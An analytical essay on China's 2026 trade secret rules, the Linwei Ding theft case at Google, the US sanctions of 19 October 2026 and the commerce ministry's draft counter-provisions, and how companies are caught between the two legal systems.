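In *Law and Innovation* (2017), Ivan Png studied how companies' research spending changed as US states adopted the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model statute that made protection clearer and often stronger. Spending rose among larger companies and those in high-technology industries. This supports the argument that protecting trade secrets encourages investment, but gives less reason to expect a benefit for small companies.

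Contigiani, Hsu and Barankay reached a less favourable result in *Trade Secrets and Innovation* (2018). They studied the "inevitable disclosure" doctrine, which lets an American court stop someone from taking a job that would inevitably lead them to reveal a former employer's secrets, even if the employer can't show that they have taken anything. When states adopted the doctrine, their inventors' patenting record worsened relative to that of inventors elsewhere.

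The study's results fit better with the explanation that patents fell because inventors who cannot easily change jobs have less reason to impress other employers with good patents. The study did not find that the fall happened because fewer inventors moved and combined ideas from different companies. Some companies may also have kept inventions secret instead of patenting them, so a fall in patents need not mean an equal fall in innovation.

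Michigan offers more direct evidence on non-competes. The state refused to enforce them until 1985, when legislators repealed the ban, apparently by accident. Marx, Strumsky and Fleming found in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (2009) that after the repeal, inventors in Michigan changed employers less often than inventors in comparable states. The effect was stronger for those who specialized in narrow technical fields, as many AI researchers do.

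These results are all hard to apply to the 2026 rules. Png studied statutes that companies could use in court, whereas SAMR mainly changed the instructions for officials, who had been handling few cases. If few companies complain, the rules will probably have little effect on research budgets. China's 2017 and 2019 amendments are closer to the changes Png studied, because they altered the statute itself.

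The 2026 rules do not let officials forbid someone to take a job, so the study of inevitable disclosure is more useful as a warning. If officials treated every memory of a failed experiment as a secret, an AI researcher could do little useful work for a competitor, and the practical effect would be similar to a ban. The Michigan study is more relevant to the labour ministry's guidelines, and suggests that narrower non-competes would let more specialists change jobs.

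Measuring the effect in China is difficult because legislators and SAMR changed the law for the whole country at once, leaving no province under the old rules for comparison. Researchers could instead compare industries that rely heavily on secrecy with those that rely on patents, but American export controls and the rapid growth of AI have also affected those industries differently.

It is also too early to measure what the 2026 rules have done to innovation. By early December they had been in force for six months, so companies had not published a full year of research spending under them. Chinese patent applications are not normally published for 18 months. Researchers could count job changes sooner, for example from professional profiles, but would still have to separate the effect of the rules from the effects of the 2025 non-compete reforms, the travel limits and the very high pay AI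 companies were offering.

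## Foreign companies and the dispute with the United States

Under the 2026 rules, a foreign company can complain to a Chinese market regulator if its trade secrets are stolen, and a Chinese competitor can file a complaint against the foreign company. In October 2026, the US and Chinese governments also began to quarrel openly over trade secrets. The US State Department imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities over secrets stolen from Google. A week later, China's commerce ministry published a draft that would let it punish foreign entities for taking Chinese secrets.

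### A remedy open to foreign owners

Suppose a German manufacturer of industrial cameras sends its drawings to a supplier in Suzhou, and the supplier starts selling copies of the cameras under its own name. The German company can file the same complaint as a Chinese company could.

The supplier's location could complicate the complaint. Complaints about technical secrets go to regulators in cities that are divided into districts. According to Lusheng Law Firm, these are all prefecture-level cities except Dongguan, Zhongshan, Danzhou and Jiayuguan. Dongguan and Zhongshan are export manufacturing centres in Guangdong, so a foreign company with a supplier there may first have to ask the provincial regulator which office will take its case.

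SAMR says foreign owners benefit, and cites cases in Shanghai and Jiangsu in which regulators punished the theft of secrets from foreign-invested companies. Yao Lei mentioned these cases in August but gave no names, dates or fines. Two of the six typical cases that SAMR published two days later came from Yangpu in Shanghai and Liyang in Jiangsu, and they may be among those he meant.

During SAMR's June campaign, which also covered foreign-related protection, local regulators held 1,514 training events for about 27,000 companies and discussed trade secret protection with about 16,000 companies at 2,196 meetings. These figures show that officials explained the rules widely, but not whether a foreign company can expect to win against a large local employer. Assessing that would require figures on how often complaints from foreign and Chinese companies lead to a penalty.

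### What worries foreign companies

A foreign company faces more risk when someone else files the complaint. If the German camera maker hired an engineer from the Suzhou software company, his former employer could report that the job gave the camera maker an opportunity to obtain its secrets. Officials might then ask to see the German company's own code and training data, and the company would have to reveal these secrets to disprove the accusation. According to Faegre Drinker, Article 20 requires suspected infringers, interested parties and other relevant people to provide materials truthfully.

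The officials' duty of confidentiality does not cover the outside experts whom either side may bring in to compare the two companies' technology. The German company would be wise to get a written confidentiality undertaking from each expert, which would create a duty under Article 12.

This problem is milder for complainants, because they choose what to submit. But if an American company's technical documents are subject to US export controls, giving them to a Chinese official can count as an export, so the company might need a US licence before it could use them to prove its case.

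Article 29 applies the rules to some infringements outside China. As under Article 40 of the statute, the conduct must disrupt competition and harm businesses or consumers in China. Suppose Lin, the engineer who copied the Suzhou company's files, had joined a competitor in California. The rules could apply if the competitor used the files to improve software that it sold to Chinese factories. They probably could not apply if it sold nothing in China and did not affect the market there.

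Investigating would be difficult even in the first case, because SAMR's officials have no power to search an office in California. They could question a Chinese subsidiary, inspect its files and fine it if it had taken part. A company with no staff or property in China would have little reason to pay a fine.

American law also covers some trade secret thefts committed abroad. In 2011, in *TianRui v. International Trade Commission*, a US appeal court upheld an import ban on railway wheels that TianRui, a Chinese company, had made with an American company's secret process. TianRui had hired employees from a Chinese firm that held a licence for the process, and the theft took place entirely in China. Importing the wheels linked the case to the American market. Article 29 depends on a similar link to the Chinese market, so its reach is not unusual in itself.

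Foreign companies may worry more about Article 26, which lets officials impose the higher range of fines if an infringement endangers national or public interests. The article also applies to Chinese infringers, but an official might more readily see a threat to the national interest when an American company uses a semiconductor secret. None of the fines in SAMR's six typical cases reached the higher range, so there is no sign yet that regulators use the power this way.

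The maximum fine of 5 million yuan would be small for a large multinational. An order to destroy its products and stop using a production process could cost it far more, and officials can issue such an order even in ordinary cases.

Article 28 deals with the boundary between trade secrets and state secrets. State secrets come under a separate law, and passing them to foreigners can lead to life imprisonment. A company can usually recognise its own trade secrets because it decides what to protect, but it cannot be as sure what the state regards as secret, particularly when it buys data about energy, minerals or infrastructure.

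Two older cases help explain the concern. In 2009 Chinese authorities detained Stern Hu, an executive of the mining company Rio Tinto, on suspicion of stealing state secrets. Prosecutors later charged him with bribery and obtaining trade secrets, and a Shanghai court sentenced him to ten years in 2010. Also in 2010, a Beijing court sentenced Xue Feng, an American geologist, to eight years over a database of Chinese oil wells that he had helped his American employer buy. His supporters said officials had classified the database only after the purchase. The risk predates the 2026 rules, which do little to remove it.

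### The files from Google

Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, worked as a software engineer at Google in California. According to the indictment that American prosecutors filed in March 2024, he began uploading confidential files to a personal cloud account in May 2022 and continued for about a year. The files described the chips and software that Google uses to train large AI models. Prosecutors said he copied the text into a note-taking program on his work laptop and converted the notes to PDF files, which made the transfers harder to detect.

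ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), a report by the Associated Press, adds that the engineer was secretly working with two China-based companies at the time. He founded one of them, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. The State Department says he advertised his experience at Google and claimed that Zhisuan could reproduce Google's AI infrastructure.

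On 29 January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. According to *China’s Second Draft of Amended Criminal Law Retains Trade Secret Provision*, an article by the American patent law firm SLW, economic espionage requires a theft meant to benefit a foreign government or a body or agent acting for one. Ordinary theft of trade secrets is a crime regardless of who benefits. The maximum sentence is 15 years for each count of espionage and ten for each count of theft.

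A judge later dismissed the espionage counts, left the seven theft counts in place, and sentenced Ding to 12 months in prison. The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal, so a higher court could restore the espionage convictions.

American officials can cite a jury's finding that an engineer stole thousands of pages of AI secrets while he was building a company in China, while Chinese officials can reply that no conviction for stealing those secrets on behalf of the Chinese state currently stands. The case shows little about how Chinese companies in general have made progress in AI, since it concerns one engineer and a small start-up.

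Ding's method closely resembles Lin's in the invented Suzhou case. If Ding had worked for a Chinese company, sending the files to a personal cloud account without permission would have infringed Article 10 of the 2026 rules. Google could complain about Zhisuan to a regulator in Shanghai, but it would need leads suggesting that Zhisuan was still using the files or had stopped less than two years earlier. It would also have to describe some of its most valuable technology to Chinese officials, so a complaint is very unlikely.

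### The sanctions of 19 October

The State Department could act before the appeal was decided because the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act does not require a criminal conviction. The act, which became law on 5 January 2023, lets the president impose sanctions on foreign people and companies that knowingly engage in, or benefit from, significant theft of Americans' trade secrets. The theft must have happened on or after that date and must pose a significant threat to US security, foreign policy, economic health or financial stability. The act does not require proof that a foreign government benefited.

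On 19 October 2026 the department applied the act to Zhisuan and four other entities. One was MiraclePlus, a start-up programme that had given Zhisuan seed money in exchange for a stake, and the other three were linked to it. Mr. Sanctions' *October 19, 2026* (2026), a blog post that reproduces the US Treasury's listing, identifies two of the three as funds that MiraclePlus set up in 2020 and 2022. The third is a partnership dating from November 2019.

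The Treasury listed five sanctions against these entities:

- It blocked their property and banned transactions with them, except for importing goods.
- US financial institutions may not lend any of them more than US$10 million in a 12-month period, apart from some exceptions.
- They may not take part in foreign exchange transactions under US jurisdiction.
- Banks may not make payments under US jurisdiction in which they have an interest.
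- Americans may not buy significant amounts of their shares or debt.

The first measure bars Americans from dealing with a fund at all, so they cannot lend to it or buy its shares. The act requires at least five sanctions on each entity, which explains why the other measures are included even though they look redundant. The Treasury also issued general licences, which give standing permission for some transactions that the sanctions would otherwise forbid.

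Including MiraclePlus and its funds is the most debatable part of the measure. An investor in a start-up may profit from stolen secrets without knowing about the theft. The State Department publicly accused Zhisuan of knowingly engaging in or benefiting from theft, but it is not clear what evidence the department had against the funds. The act also allows sanctions on entities that gave significant support to the theft or have certain ownership links with those responsible, so officials may have relied on one of those grounds.

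The Chinese rules are narrower on this point because Article 14 requires that a party obtain, use or disclose a secret, and an investor that merely holds shares does none of these.

China's commerce ministry replied on 20 October with a statement that called the sanctions egregious and accused the United States of stigmatising Chinese companies. It attributed the rapid growth of Chinese AI companies to basic research, sustained investment and open cooperation, and denied any connection with theft. The statement did not discuss Ding's conviction. The ministry urged Washington to correct its mistake quickly and threatened "necessary measures" if it did not.

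The sanctions are separate from the American accusations of distillation, since Ding copied internal documents.

### The commerce ministry's draft

On 26 October the commerce ministry published its draft Special Provisions on Protecting Chinese Trade Secrets (保护中国商业秘密特别规定). Its department of treaties and law collected comments until 24 November, according to the Beijing News (新京报). The ministry does not appear to have issued a final version by early December, so the draft has no legal force.

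The draft targets foreign entities that infringe Chinese trade secrets in international trade and related activities. Yin reports that the conduct must also harm China's sovereignty, security or development interests, or pose a real threat to them. "Development interests" is a very broad term. Theft of a military chip design would plainly qualify, but an official might also argue that theft of a commercial battery recipe threatened an industry China wanted to develop.

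The commerce ministry would investigate whether the conduct had caused such harm. Companies, other organisations and individuals could report infringements or make suggestions. It is less clear who would decide whether a trade secret existed and whether someone had infringed it. If the ministry waited for a court or a market regulator to decide, a foreign company could at least contest the facts in an ordinary case. If the ministry decided itself, it would need technical experts and procedures like those in SAMR's rules.

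Yicai's *商务部就《保护中国商业秘密特别规定（征求意见稿）》公开征求意见* (2026), a short report by a financial news outlet, gives the Chinese wording of the measures. The ministry could:

- restrict or ban the entity's trade with China in goods, technology and services, and ban exports of relevant items to it
- restrict or ban new investment by it in China
- restrict or ban the entry of its personnel, vehicles, ships or aircraft
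- restrict or cancel its personnel's work permits and their right to stay or live in China
- impose a fine according to the seriousness of the case
- take other necessary measures

The trade measures could severely harm a company that buys parts from China or sells much of its output there. The investment measure is milder because it covers only new investment and would not by itself force a company to sell an existing factory. Under the fourth measure, if the German camera maker's head office had used stolen secrets, an employee in Shanghai who knew nothing about it might have to leave the country. This would depend on how the ministry interpreted "relevant personnel" (相关人员).

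A company could ask the ministry to change or lift the restrictions after it stopped the infringement, removed the danger and paid compensation. The ministry would decide whether to keep, suspend, change or cancel them. In special circumstances, a Chinese company could also apply for permission to deal with a restricted entity. Permission would help a Chinese manufacturer that depended on a foreign supplier's machine, and would let the ministry limit the damage to China's economy.

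It is uncertain whom the draft would protect. Its title refers to Chinese trade secrets, and the ministry's notice refers to Chinese right holders (中国权利人). The Suzhou company would clearly be one. A Shanghai subsidiary of a German group might be one too, because it is a Chinese legal person, but its secrets may belong to the parent company in Germany. Under SAMR's rules, it makes no difference if the parent owns the secrets, because a foreign owner can complain directly. Hu Qimu, a professor at Huaqiao University, told Yin that both Chinese and foreign companies need trade secret protection. A clear definition of "Chinese right holder" would make it easier to judge whether the draft would protect both.

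Under Article 91 of the Legislation Law, the ministry would also need a legal basis for each measure. Its notice cites the Foreign Trade Law and other laws, and Yin adds the Anti-Unfair Competition Law. The draft requires fines to be "in accordance with the law" (依法). An important question about the final text will therefore be whether the Foreign Trade Law allows all six measures when the only misconduct is trade secret infringement.

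### The June rules, the draft and the American act

*China seeks public comments on trade secret protection rules* (Zhong, 2026) summarised the draft for China Daily without mentioning SAMR's rules. The two are easy to confuse because both come from Chinese ministries and concern trade secret protection, but the draft has more in common with the American act.

| | SAMR's 2026 rules | Commerce ministry's draft | American act |
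|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | In force since 1 June | Comments closed on 24 November | In force since January 2023 |
| Who can be a target | Any infringer, Chinese or foreign | Foreign entities | Foreign people and entities |
| Trigger | Infringement of a trade secret | Infringement that harms or really threatens national interests | Significant theft from Americans that poses a significant national threat |
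| Who decides | Local market regulators | The commerce ministry | The president, through the State Department in this case |
| Main penalties | Orders to stop, confiscation, fines up to 5 million yuan | Limits on trade, investment, entry and residence; fines | Blocked property; limits on banking, loans and investment |
| Way out | An order generally lasts until the information is no longer a trade secret | Stop, remove the danger, pay compensation and apply to the ministry | The president certifies that the activity has ended, or grants a waiver |

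The draft and the American act both add a national interest condition to what would otherwise be a dispute between two companies, and both leave the decision to the executive. The strongest American measure is to exclude a company from dollar payments, which matter to almost any international business, while China's strongest measures are to withhold goods whose production it dominates and to close its very large market.

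The draft gives more weight to the victim than the American act does, since compensation is one of the steps towards lifting the restrictions. The American act focuses mainly on ending the theft, so a sanctioned company that stopped using the secrets might satisfy the president without paying Google anything, although Google could still sue it.

Suppose again that Lin joined a Californian competitor, which used her files in software that it sold to Chinese factories. Under the June rules, a regulator could fine the competitor and order it to stop, but could not ban its other products or cancel its employees' residence permits. Under the draft, the commerce ministry could do both, but only if it found that the theft of inspection software threatened China's interests. Such a finding seems unlikely in an ordinary dispute between two software firms, but it would be easier to argue for if the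 software were essential to making advanced chips.

Huo Jianguo, a former head of the commerce ministry's research academy, drew much the same distinction in the Global Times. He said the existing rules deal with general infringement, while the draft links infringement to sovereignty and security. Huo is an insider, but his account matches the texts.

If the draft became law, the two procedures could overlap. A company could face a trade ban after a fine, but the market regulator and the commerce ministry probably could not both fine it for the same act, because China's Administrative Penalty Law forbids fining the same violation twice.

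### Whether the draft is an answer to the sanctions

The timing suggests that the draft is a response to the American act. The commerce ministry threatened "necessary measures" on 20 October and published the draft six days later. The titles are also similar. The ministry's statement gives the Chinese name of the American act as 保护美国知识产权法, "law protecting American intellectual property", and the draft is called "special provisions protecting Chinese trade secrets". The title of SAMR's rules doesn't include the word "Chinese".

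Hu told Yin that Chinese officials had given no sign of a connection, and described the draft as part of a wider effort to strengthen the law on foreign trade and investment.

Good evidence supports Hu's description, because the commerce ministry had used most of the draft's contents before. In September 2020 it issued provisions on an "unreliable entity list" of foreign companies. These provisions used nearly the same words and order as the new draft to let the ministry restrict trade, investment, entry and residence, impose fines and take other necessary measures. They also let Chinese companies apply for permission to deal with a listed entity.

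The 2020 provisions already covered foreign entities whose conduct in international trade endangered China's sovereignty, security or development interests. The ministry could arguably have used them against a foreign company that stole an important secret, so the draft would add less power than its list of penalties suggests. It would mainly name trade secret infringement as a ground for penalties and make compensation part of how a company gets them lifted.

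The ministry had also introduced similar measures four months earlier, in its rules of 22 June on supply chain investigations. Feng and Wang (2026), lawyers writing for the law firm King & Wood Mallesons, analyse these rules in *商务部《产业链供应链安全调查工作办法》视角下的反制与出口管制*. The rules let the ministry ban trade, investment and entry when a foreign entity harms China's supply chains by discriminating against Chinese companies or breaking off normal dealings. Investigations have no fixed deadline, consultation with the foreign side is optional, and the ministry can decide a case even if the foreign company does not take part. Officials could have written the October draft quickly by copying from these texts, but they could also have been preparing it for months.

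The draft's date is weaker evidence of a response to an American measure than it looks. The two governments were arguing about so many things that autumn that a draft published in almost any week of October would have followed some American measure by a few days. On 11 September, the commerce ministry told the United States to stop spying on China and its companies. On 20 October, it answered questions about an American order excluding Chinese companies from federal procurement. Four days later, it objected to a Treasury proposal to tighten limits on American investment in China, which it called discriminatory, according to Xinhua's *China voices firm opposition to U.S. proposal to expand outbound investment curbs* (2026).

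China had responded to American trade secret policy with similar law before. In 2020, Chinese legislators considered making it a crime to steal, buy or illegally supply trade secrets for foreign organisations or individuals. SLW suggested that American prosecutions may have encouraged the proposal, citing US Justice Department figures showing that 80% of economic espionage prosecutions since 2018 alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state. Legislators adopted the new offence that December, and it carries a prison sentence even if the owner of the secret cannot prove a particular loss. In August 2026, Liu Taizong of the national prosecution service linked trade secrets with technological security when describing this kind of case.

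Most likely, the American act influenced the draft's design and the sanctions affected when the commerce ministry published it. The ministry had nearly four years to study the act before October 2026. It probably did not write new rules in six days, but it may well have decided in those days that an existing text was ready. This is an inference from the dates and the wording, and a drafting history from the ministry could disprove it.

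Even if the draft was meant as a response to the State Department, it was restrained. It imposed nothing on any American company, and the month-long comment period gave Washington time to reply. Sanctions on a named American company would have matched the State Department's action much more closely.

### Companies caught between two governments

On 30 November the State Department and two other parts of the US government issued an advisory warning American companies about growing risks in China. Scripps News' *Trump administration issues new warning to US companies about risks in China* (2026) reports that recent Chinese measures had made it riskier for companies to comply with American law. China Money Network's *U.S. Agencies Warn of Heightened China Business Risks* (2026) describes six new State Council decrees identified in the advisory. One could expose companies to fines, confiscation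 or criminal penalties for obeying American sanctions and export controls. Others deal with supply chains, critical minerals and outbound investment.

Neither SAMR's trade secret rules nor the commerce ministry's draft is among the six decrees. Both come from ministries rather than the State Council, which may explain the omission. But the advisory also went beyond trade and investment, warning that new legal procedures could weaken the protection of semiconductor designs or let Chinese authorities take over the rights to them against the owner's wishes. The three agencies could have mentioned the June rules there too if they had seen them as a serious threat to American companies.

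The commerce ministry rejected the advisory the next day. Xinhua's *Chinese commerce ministry firmly opposes U.S. business advisory on China* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who called the new Chinese measures defensive and said they were not aimed at any particular country. The spokesperson also said that companies that obeyed Chinese law had nothing to worry about and that American restrictions were the real source of business risk. The spokesperson cited a 2026 survey by the US-China Business Council, which represents American companies that trade with China. In it, 92% of companies reported that their operations in China were profitable, and 95% considered them important to their global competitiveness.

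These figures help explain why American companies stay in China, but they are weak evidence of how safe those companies' secrets are. A company can make a profit in China while a supplier copies its designs. It may also consider the market important enough to accept a risk it would refuse elsewhere.

The spokesperson's reassurance is hardest to accept for a company whose obligations in the two countries conflict, because it could face legal trouble even if it has never taken anyone's trade secret. Suppose one of the MiraclePlus funds asks an American bank's Shanghai branch to make a payment. The sanctions of 19 October forbid the bank to process it. If the bank refuses, it may break the Chinese decree against obeying foreign sanctions, and the fund could sue it in a Chinese court under the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021.
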